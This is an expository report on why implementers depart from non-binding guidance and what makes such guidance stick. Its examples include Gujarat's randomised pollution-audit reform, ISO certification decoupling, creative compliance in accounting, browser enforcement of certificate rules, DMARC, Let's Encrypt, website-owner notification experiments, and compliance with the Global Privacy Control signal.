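The auditors' readings had been very inaccurate. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. If plants had been adjusting their emissions to stay barely legal, the rechecks would also have clustered just below the limit. The most likely explanation is that auditors made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

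### What changed under the new rules

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, with the same staff and equipment, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme, and more training would probably not have achieved it.

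Some false reporting continued at plants under the new rules. Auditors there reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the rechecks fell in that range.

Plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had submitted an audit, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, although J-PAL describes a fall in both.

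The average also depends heavily on the dirtiest plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It ordered a closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. An honest audit report was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, which were the plants that cleaned up. If the regulator had never acted on audits, making them more accurate might have changed little.

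Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began, but not at plants under the old rules. The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't assigned at random.

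The reform looks affordable. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

The trial lasted only two years, and auditors and recheckers might learn to collude over a longer period. The researchers also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Gujarat's audit market was small, and its audits were cheap and openly distrusted. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose, though the researchers note that reputation has not reliably kept American financial audits honest. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified firms, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random.

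Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns the auditors at random.

National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopt only part of this design. One rule requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business under audit) among an auditor's duties. The rules ban financial ties between auditors and the businesses they audit, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards are vacant, so there may be few officials to act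 on an honest report.

### After the assessor leaves

Even an accurate assessment describes only how things were when it was made. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked its members every year. The FTC alleged in November 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, regretted that the company had fallen short of its own standards but called the problems isolated and said it had done most of the reviews.

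Members whose reviews were skipped kept displaying a seal that visitors had reason to think was less than a year old, though a skipped review doesn't prove that a member's practices had got worse.

Drift is harder to detect when the standard is about how an organisation works. ISO 9001 (quality), ISO 14001 (environmental management) and ISO/IEC 42001 (AI) are management-system standards, which cover an organisation's processes and set no performance level for its products. A factory with ISO 14001 can pollute more than one without it. The auditor looks for records, procedures and signs that staff follow them, and staff who know the date of the visit can prepare all of this beforehand.

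Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied certified organisations in Canada and found that some followed the standard largely for show, with documents that had little connection to daily work. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared certified facilities with each other. Some had put ISO 14001 into practice much more thoroughly than others and had better environmental performance, but their certificates did not distinguish them from the rest.

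Other studies have found that certified firms do better on average. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American facilities with ISO 14001 complied better with air pollution law. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster.

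These findings are compatible with Boiral's, since the average can improve even if many firms do only the minimum. But firms were not certified at random, and well-run firms may have been more likely to seek certificates, which would be the opposite of what Edelman found at TRUSTe. In that case, a certificate could help a customer choose a good supplier even if the standard hadn't changed how that supplier worked.

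## Why do compliant implementers depart from what the guidance intends?

Two factories can hold the same ISO 14001 certificate although only one uses the standard in its daily work. The managers of the other may have wanted the certificate for show, or they may never have understood what the standard required. The remedy depends on the reason. People who don't know how to configure a server won't learn how from being fined, while a site owner who earns money from ignoring refusals will keep doing so even with a better configuration tool.

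Departures within one industry can have several causes. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that firms under identical pressure departed from their own policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some departures were deliberate, while others were unplanned.

### Unclear text and lack of skill

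Some departures happen because the wording is ambiguous. McBarnet (2001) points out in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* that tax legislators can't foresee every case and that their words are open to more than one reading. *Constructing Compliance*, another study of tax, questions the usual assumption that people at least agree on the core of a rule and differ only at its edges. Experienced WCAG evaluators often disagree about whether a page meets a criterion, and French and Italian regulators contradict each other on cookie banners.

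Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, as it does among WCAG evaluators, who miss real problems and also report false ones. But the mistakes on cookie banners mostly favour the site. Over half of the British sites in one study ticked optional boxes in advance, consenting on their visitors' behalf. Unclear text may leave site owners room for interpretation, but it doesn't explain why they mostly interpret it in their own favour.

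Lack of skill explains weak encryption better than self-interest does, since hardly anyone gains from it. An OECD (1993) paper lists failure of understanding first among the sources of non-compliance. For example, trained students copied cipher settings from whichever web page they found. The strongest evidence comes from Squarespace, where nearly all customers got TLS 1.3 within about a month without having to learn or want anything new.

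Poor tools also explain many ignored refusals, because they let unlabelled scripts run unnoticed. They explain missing reject buttons less well. About half the sites using the two leading consent platforms had a reject button, so the other half probably could have had one too.

### Effort that goes to the test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many people earn a fixed wage when employers could pay them by results. Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. Critics of performance pay for teachers, for example, feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

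In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure one task without error and the other not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best reward for each extra unit of measured effort is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other task, and an hour on the other task is worth twice as much, the best reward is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the employer should pay a fixed wage even though the measurement is perfect.

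The fraction can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier. The employer should then reward the measured task more. For example, a developer who labels buttons to satisfy a scanner may start thinking about people who use screen readers and fix problems the scanner can't detect. So in this model, testing doesn't always backfire.

An automated scan could make the less accessible of two websites look better. If a website has 100 accessibility barriers and a scanner can detect 40 of them, an owner who fixes only those 40 gets a clean report but leaves 60 barriers. An owner who instead fixes the 50 most harmful barriers, 20 of which the scanner can detect, leaves only 50, but the report lists 20 errors. A buyer who compares the reports will choose the worse site. The second report would look worse even if both owners made the same number of repairs. If the second owner fixed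 only the 40 most harmful barriers, 16 of them detectable, both sites would have 60 left, and the second report would list 24 errors even though that site's remaining barriers were less harmful.

This explanation fits owners who need a clean report for a customer or a regulator. It explains little about the million home pages that WebAIM scans, because most of them fail on faults that any scanner can detect, and owners trying to pass the test would have fixed those first.

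Cookie banners look like a better match, though the evidence is incomplete. Reject buttons spread across Europe while many popular sites went on using cookies that visitors had refused. The studies of ignored refusals don't go back far enough to show whether site owners moved effort from honouring refusals to adding buttons or had never put effort into honouring them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting work that is only partly measurable, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest. The pollution audit trial in Gujarat instead rechecked auditors' readings to measure their accuracy, which nobody had done before, and later paid auditors for being accurate.

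### Departures that pay

Some implementers understand the guidance but decide that following it costs too much. Suppose full compliance costs 20,000 euros and the penalty for non-compliance is 500,000 euros. A firm that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection is above 4%, because the expected penalty is then more than 20,000 euros. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty is 5,000 euros, so the firm won't comply.

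A firm usually has more than these two options, and some of the others look like compliance. With a 5% chance of detection for a firm that does nothing, the choices might be as follows (all the figures are invented):

| What the firm does | Cost | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 5% | €500,000 | €25,000 |
| Complies in full | €20,000 | 0% | None | €20,000 |
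| Buys a notice that survives a quick look | €2,000 | 1% | €500,000 | €7,000 |
| Pays for an arguable legal defence | €3,000 | 5% | €100,000 | €8,000 |

A regulator who raises the chance of detection but checks only briefly will push this firm towards the notice rather than full compliance.

The calculation fits missing reject buttons well. In one experiment, removing the button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, so including one can be expensive. French sites added buttons after their regulator penalised Google and Meta. The buttons hadn't become cheaper, so the owners may have raised their estimate of the odds of a penalty. But no one seems to have asked them what they thought the odds were, and firms also care about their reputations.

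The legal defence in the table is what McBarnet calls creative compliance, which means following the letter of the law in a way that defeats its purpose. Even if the argument fails in court, the firm has still applied the law rather than ignored it, and this protects it from the sanctions and stigma of plain non-compliance.

McBarnet's main example comes from British accounting. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Under a 1985 law, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So A and its bank each took half of B's shares and appointed half of its directors, but A's directors had two votes each. A controlled the board's decisions but kept B's debts out of its own accounts.

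Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded by forming 50-50 joint ventures in which neither partner admitted to control. Accounting regulators tried a general principle that companies must report the substance of a transaction. The principle took nine years to be adopted, and when companies demanded examples of how it would apply, some treated the examples as new rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used the principle once, against a small company. McBarnet concludes that broader wording won't be enough unless attitudes to the law also change.

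Creative compliance seems fairly rare in the evidence on websites and certificates. Pre-ticked boxes and ignored refusals don't qualify, because they break the letter of the law as well as its spirit. Charging visitors who refuse cookies is closer to creative compliance, because the site's owner can argue that visitors still have a choice. A WCAG claim that covers only a site's five best pages would be a clear example, but the accessibility studies didn't count such claims.

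### Policies kept apart from the work

A policy can have little effect even when nobody intends to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because other people expect them to. A company with a safety department looks responsible, and this helps it win support whether or not the department prevents accidents.

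The structure an organization is expected to have may suit its actual work badly, and close inspection would put the mismatch on record. So managers avoid inspecting the work. They leave it to professionals, keep the goals vague and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of structure from work "decoupling". Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore data on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

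*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. British public bodies that published the government's sample accessibility statement without filling in their own details had the first kind of gap. A site has the second kind if it faithfully applies a W3C-recommended technique and blind visitors still run into the problem the technique was supposed to solve. More inspection can close the first gap but not the second, because an inspector would find that the site had followed the recommendation.

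Meyer and Rowan's account closely fits certified factories whose ISO 14001 documents have little connection to daily work. It may also fit American agencies, since an agency can look better by testing less, but a shortage of staff could also explain why many don't test routinely.

Decoupling is hard to refute because almost any gap between policy and practice can count as an example. But it does predict that organisations will avoid information about their own performance, even when it is free. British public bodies fixed 55% of the faults that auditors listed for them, which is partial evidence against this prediction. Many of these bodies were probably not protecting a façade, although the auditors did have legal backing.

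The theory also assumes that policymakers are sincere, which *Do policymakers mean what they say?* (Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen, 2024) challenges. If a government wants only the appearance of control, an organisation that supplies the appearance has done what the government wanted. Gujarat's regulator seems to have wanted more than that, since it took part in the trial that exposed the false readings and then changed the rules. Under the old audit scheme, many plants had paid less than a proper audit cost, which might suggest otherwise.

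### Organisations that shape what counts as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that organisations can change what others accept as compliance. In her theory, legal endogeneity, the process starts with a vague law, such as a ban on discrimination. Employers respond by creating complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. These spread until they look like the normal way to comply, and lawyers and judges then treat having them as evidence that an employer obeys the law.

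*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) studied a representative sample of American federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fair treatment from the presence of structures such as complaints procedures without examining whether they worked. The association was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It may not be causal, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its complaints procedure only to support the decision.

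Krieger and colleagues cite research that found that some structures do work. Hiring and promotion goals for which an employer was accountable increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applied the theory to privacy after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and vendors. He argues that training sessions, audits and paper trails now take the place of protecting people's data. But a critic quoted in Axios's *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) said it would be wrong to conclude that privacy assessments aren't working. Vendors now do part of the interpreting. ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection* reports that an industry association listed 51 sellers of privacy technology in 2017 and 192 a year later, and asks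 whether lawyers or engineers design these products.

The theory is most convincing where authorities accept documents without checking them. Few EU member states compared websites' accessibility statements with test results, and American agencies often rely on a supplier's own account of what it delivers. The theory fits cookies less well, because Belgium's data protection authority examined the advertising industry's consent standard and ruled against it.

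### Receivers that accept errors

Internet engineers have a different explanation, based on the products at the other end of the connection. Under what they call the robustness principle, from a 1980 specification, software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. This helped early systems work together despite imperfect specifications.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains how tolerating faults can damage a standard over time. If a developer ships a faulty product and other products accept its messages, the developer never learns of the fault. More products copy the fault or come to depend on it, until anyone who builds something new has to support it too. For example, some TLS servers dropped the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty extension. So many of these servers were in use that browser makers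 had to avoid ending their messages this way, although the standard allowed extensions in any order.

Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most existing products reject errors, new products have to be correct before anyone can use them, and if most accept errors, new ones have to accept them too.

Internet Explorer's cookie filter blocked cookies sent without privacy codes but accepted those sent with meaningless codes, so websites had a reason to send codes but not to get them right. Web browsers also display pages with unlabelled buttons normally, so a sighted owner sees nothing wrong, while a blind visitor struggles to tell what the buttons do.

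Thomson and Schinazi propose rejecting faulty input and telling the person who can fix it. This works only if enough products do it that every new product encounters one, and if the faulty product is easy to update. Strictness is much easier before a fault has spread. A browser that refused to open pages with detectable accessibility errors would now block about 96% of popular home pages, and its users would switch to another browser.

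### What would tell the causes apart

Many of these explanations predict the same gap, so measuring it more precisely won't show which are correct. They differ in what they predict will happen when something changes.

| Cause | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear text | Clarification reduces mistakes in both directions | Nearly all mistakes benefit the implementer |
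| Lack of skill or tools | Better default settings improve practice with no new penalty | Owners switch the better settings off |
| Effort going to the test | Visible faults fall while hidden ones stay or rise | Both fall together |
| A departure that pays | Practice improves when the chance of a penalty rises | Practice is just as poor where compliance costs nothing |
| Creative compliance | New designs appear that just escape each new wording | The departures break the letter as well |
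| Decoupling | Organisations decline free and accurate tests of their own work | They ask for tests and act on the results |
| Organisations shaping compliance | Authorities accept a document without checking what lies behind it | Authorities test practice and reject the document |
| Tolerant receivers | A fault disappears soon after a major product rejects it | The fault persists although it causes failures |

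Two of the most likely causes of ignored cookie refusals are that site owners don't know how to fix the problem and that they have no reason to. An experiment could separate them. A regulator would find sites that still use refused cookies and send every owner a plain explanation of which script to label, adding a warning of a fine for a randomly chosen half. If both groups fixed their sites equally often, most owners had probably lacked the knowledge. If only the warned group acted, they had probably lacked a reason. The privacy group noyb did something similar with its complaints to sites that used OneTrust, but every complaint carried a threat, so the owners who fixed problems could have lacked either the knowledge or a reason.

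### When a departure does no harm

Some departures from guidance can be beneficial. Meyer and Rowan note that general rules often fit particular situations badly, as when a compulsory curriculum doesn't suit the pupils. An implementer with some freedom can adapt. For example, some servers adopted quantum-resistant encryption before any of the four national guidelines mentioned it. This departure from the text made their visitors safer.

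Thomson and Schinazi describe a case in which practice corrected a mistake in a standard. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which routes traffic can take. The 2006 standard required a network that received an invalid update to reset its connection with the neighbour that sent it. But the neighbour might only have passed on another network's mistake, and a reset interrupts all the routes the two networks exchange. Many operators ignored the rule and dropped only the affected route. A later standard adopted their practice and set precise rules for it.

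The same freedom protects a site owner who hides the reject button and calls it a design choice. The two cases differ partly in whom a bad decision harms. A network operator who handles errors badly may lose traffic, and so has a reason to choose well. When a site owner ignores a refusal, it harms the visitor, who usually never finds out. Engineers also knew about the BGP operators' departure and could examine it and change the standard, but an implementer who skips a SHOULD doesn't have to tell anyone.

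## What makes non-binding guidance stick?

Non-binding guidance has changed practice when somebody attached consequences to ignoring it or made it very easy to follow. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Researchers have run randomised experiments on telling website owners about faults. The evidence on the power of browser makers and mail services comes mostly from histories in which several things changed at once. Hardly anyone has measured the effects of insurance or legal safe harbours.

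### How browser makers came to police certificate issuers

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certification authority. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to an authority in the root store, a list of trusted authorities maintained by the maker of the browser or operating system. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020, *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*) point out that a root store typically contains hundreds of root certificates, each of which can be used to vouch for any website. One careless authority can therefore endanger sites that have never used it.

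The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of issuers and browser makers, writes the rules for issuers, known as the Baseline Requirements. The forum can't punish anyone, but browser makers require issuers to follow its rules to stay in their root stores. If an issuer is removed, its certificates are of little use to its customers, because visitors to their sites see a full-page warning. When Symantec told Google in 2015 that one of its roots would no longer follow the rules, Google announced that its products would stop trusting that root (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*).

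Browser makers also needed to know what issuers were doing. After several incidents with wrongly issued certificates, Google introduced and enforced a system of public records called Certificate Transparency:

1. The issuer submits each certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the certificate.
3. The browser rejects certificates that lack the required timestamps.
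4. Site owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

Issuers can still make mistakes, but they can't easily hide them, because browsers that check for timestamps reject certificates that haven't been logged. The pollution auditors in Gujarat faced no comparable scrutiny until the trial introduced rechecks.

In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers. The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Google planned to reject the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, to give websites time to replace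 them. Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to DigiCert rather than rebuild it.

Chrome acted against Entrust next. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, drawn from publicly disclosed incident reports. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but accept earlier ones until they expired. It tells them apart by their timestamps in the public logs, which are much harder to fake than a date the issuer writes itself. This matters because some issuers had previously backdated certificates to get round similar deadlines.

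### From 825 days to 47

Browser makers also wanted certificates to expire sooner. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and it becomes less reliable as domains change hands and keys leak. In 2019 the maximum lifetime was 825 days, and Google proposed cutting it to about a year. The proposal needed support from two-thirds of the issuers voting, and most of them voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that vote, and its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records the vote on a much stricter proposal.

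| | 2019 ballot | 2025 ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed maximum lifetime | About one year | 47 days, in stages |
| Issuers in favour | 11 | 25 |
| Issuers against | 20 | 0 |
| Issuers abstaining | 2 | 5 |
| Browser side in favour | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

Apple didn't accept the first result and announced in 2020 that from that September its devices would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*. Issuers couldn't sell certificates that failed on every iPhone, so the limit became universal. Ristić, who writes a newsletter on encryption, says Apple's dominance left them no choice.

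At least six issuers that voted no in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, voted yes in 2025. They may have found the arguments more convincing, or their customers may have automated more of the work. But they had also learned that a no vote might not stop Apple, so the unanimous result is weak evidence of real agreement.

The maximum validity of a TLS certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to the schedule published by Helme, a security researcher. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the first reduction took effect and that DigiCert applied it to its own certificates three weeks early.

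Shorter lifetimes also deal with a rule that people had been ignoring. The Baseline Requirements have always required issuers to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, which means website owners need to be able to replace a certificate in a day. According to the 2025 ballot, many owners weren't managing their certificates that way, issuers don't revoke consistently, and the systems browsers use to check for revoked certificates are unreliable. Browsers check the expiry date on every visit, so expiry doesn't depend on issuers or owners following the revocation rule. Replacing certificates by hand every few weeks on a large number of servers is impractical, so owners will have to automate the job, which will also make emergency replacement easier.

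### Mail services and bulk senders

Email shows how a gatekeeper can spread a standard that had been available for years. An email's sender address is easy to forge, and three standards help detect forgeries. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that one of these matches the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner specify what should happen to mail that fails. DMARC appeared in the IETF's document series in 2015 as an informational text, which obliged nobody to use it.

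In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need all three from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A shop that ignored the rule risked having its newsletters delayed, rejected or filed as spam. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion.

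That is a large change in one year, though the figure is Google's own and has no comparison group. The rule also requires less than the guidance is meant to achieve. A sender can satisfy it with a DMARC policy of "none", which requests no action against forged messages. This is a sensible first step because it lets the domain owner find legitimate mail that a stricter policy would block. But an owner who stops there meets Google's condition while still letting criminals try to send forged mail from the company's address.

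### Who holds the gatekeepers to account?

Apple overrode a vote that it had lost under the forum's own rules. Website owners, who would have to replace their certificates more often, had mostly opposed shorter certificate lifetimes. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote by citing surveys of website owners. In one, 81% of the DigiCert customers who responded opposed shorter lifetimes, and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. He also complained that nobody had published a comprehensive analysis of the security benefits.

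Decisions to remove an issuer raise a similar problem, because the browser maker investigates, decides and sets the penalty. CircleID (2017) relayed a report that Google had found at least 30,000 wrongly issued Symantec certificates, along with Symantec's strong objection. Symantec put the number at 127. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events behind the company's removal had no security implications. Neither company could appeal to an independent body. Google also issues certificates, so it was judging competitors. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) notes that each root store's owner sets its own standards, and that ethics, politics and business considerations influence them.

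The issuers' votes weren't a good measure of the public interest either. Issuers sell certificates to website owners, and the visitors a bad certificate would put at risk had no vote. In both removals, outsiders could read the evidence in public forums and incident reports. Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months' notice and left them free to buy from other issuers. It also let companies override the decision on their own networks.

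These safeguards make the power less arbitrary, but Google chose them and could drop them. An independent appeal would be an improvement, provided that browsers could still act at once in an emergency. Even then, gatekeepers would still enforce the guidance they like. Browser makers lose very little when certificates get safer, but their record on privacy is more mixed.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

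Gatekeepers' demands are easier to accept when compliance costs almost nothing. Until the mid-2010s, a website owner who wanted encryption usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the domain, install the files and remember to do it all again before the certificate expired. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and gave the work to software:

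1. A program on the web server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site.
3. The program places the file, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there.
4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) reported that Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019 and had more valid certificates in use than all other issuers combined. It ran on a small budget, and in February 2020 it said it was serving nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff.

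Browsers pushed sites to encrypt over the same period. In January 2017, Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Let's Encrypt, the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

It's hard to say how much of this rise was due to free certificates and how much to the warnings. Google had also started to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and browsers supported a faster version of the web's main protocol only over encrypted connections. The certificates and warnings probably helped each other, because the warnings gave more owners a reason to get a certificate, and owners were less annoyed by the warnings when they could remove them for free.

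Automation spread the certificates but not all the assurances people associated with them. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so a criminal with a domain can get a certificate as easily as a bank can. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that about three-quarters of phishing sites were using encryption by the end of 2019. These sites' certificates were correct, but visitors who had learned to look for the padlock as a sign of honesty were mistaken about what it meant.

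### A shared test suite for browsers

Browsers once displayed the same page in widely different ways, partly because their makers read the same specifications differently. Browser makers now share a public collection called Web Platform Tests, in which each test turns a passage of a specification into a small page with a known correct result. A developer who finds a passage ambiguous can look up the test's correct result or argue for changing the test.

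In a yearly project called Interop, browser makers and others agree on a list of features to fix and publish a score for each browser. The headline score counts only tests that pass in every participating browser, so one lagging browser lowers it. During Interop 2024, it rose from under 50% to about 95%. No law required them to do this. The makers wanted websites to work in their browsers, and web developers could see from a public chart which company was behind.

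However, the makers choose the features by consensus, so the list favours work that all of them are willing to do. JPEG XL, an image format that many developers had asked for, did not make the 2024 list. A high score therefore shows that the makers did what they had agreed to do, but gives little information about the features they disagree on. The method also depends on requirements that a program can test, and accessibility guidance is weakest in that respect.

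### Telling owners what is wrong

If many departures are honest mistakes, telling people about them should help. Three teams tested this with control groups and got very different results.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) contacted the operators of thousands of insecure systems, including industrial equipment that anyone could reach over the internet. Messages worked best when they contained full details and went straight to the network's registered contact rather than through national cybersecurity response teams. Most recipients still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their systems, and reminders did not help.

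Stock and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tried to reach the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) were read. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, so the campaign can't have produced many more than two fixes for every 100 reports. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

Maass and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, did far better. They wrote to the owners of German websites that used Google Analytics without a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses, which exposed the owners to legal liability. The experiment covered 4,754 sites and varied the sender, the medium and the reason given for acting:

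| Group | Share that fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| No message | 9.2% |
| All owners who got a message | 56.6% |
| Email from computer scientists about privacy | 33.9% |
| Letter from a legal research group about the law | 76.3% |

The last two rows differ in three ways, so the mention of the law can't account for the whole gap. Some owners probably distrusted unexpected email, and a paper letter is harder to miss. But the researchers also found that presenting the fault as a legal problem raised the repair rate, which suggests that many owners had lacked a reason to act as well as knowledge of the fault. All the messages linked to a free tool for checking the site, and the repair was a small change to the code. A letter would probably prompt fewer repairs if the fault took weeks to fix or earned the owner money.

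### Two privacy signals, one with a law behind it

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) come close to a natural experiment on the effect of legal force. Both let people state a preference once in the browser instead of on every site. The browser adds a short line to each request, "DNT: 1" for Do Not Track and "Sec-GPC: 1" for GPC, and neither is hard for a website to read.

Do Not Track is a browser signal, dating from 2009, that millions of people used to ask websites not to track them. Every major browser adopted it, but it never had legal force, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. W3C spent years on a specification for the signal and a companion document on how websites should respond, then gave up on both. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes this to insufficient deployment, and W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* reports no widespread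 sign that websites or advertising companies planned to support the recommended practices.

California law backs GPC. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their data, and state regulations already require businesses that do either to treat a signal like GPC as a valid request to stop (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, 2026). In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in a case over ignoring GPC signals.

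Two studies have measured whether websites respond to the Global Privacy Control signal: *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026). Both groups sent the signal and then read the strings of code in which many sites record a visitor's choice for advertisers.

| Study | Date | Sites counted | Recorded the opt-out |
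|---|---|---|---|
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson, older string | August 2025 | 1,310 | 46.6% |
| Aziz and Wilson, newer string | August 2025 | 1,092 | 47.2% |

The law seems to have made a large difference, since nearly half of these sites respond to GPC while hardly any committed to Do Not Track. The comparison is imperfect because GPC makes a narrower request, about selling and sharing, whereas people argued for years over what "tracking" meant. The percentages also leave out sites with no such string, which were about four-fifths of the popular sites in Aziz and Wilson's sample. Some of those sites have no data to sell and some may honour the signal in another way, but others probably ignore it.

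Recording a refusal is also easier than honouring it. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertising companies in their data never received either kind of string from the websites. They also compared several ways of opting out, including GPC and the sites' own consent tools. After an opt-out, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5–7% stopped loading them completely. Some of the remaining traffic may be lawful, because a website can keep using companies that have contracted to use the data only on its behalf. Those contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily tell which traffic they cover.

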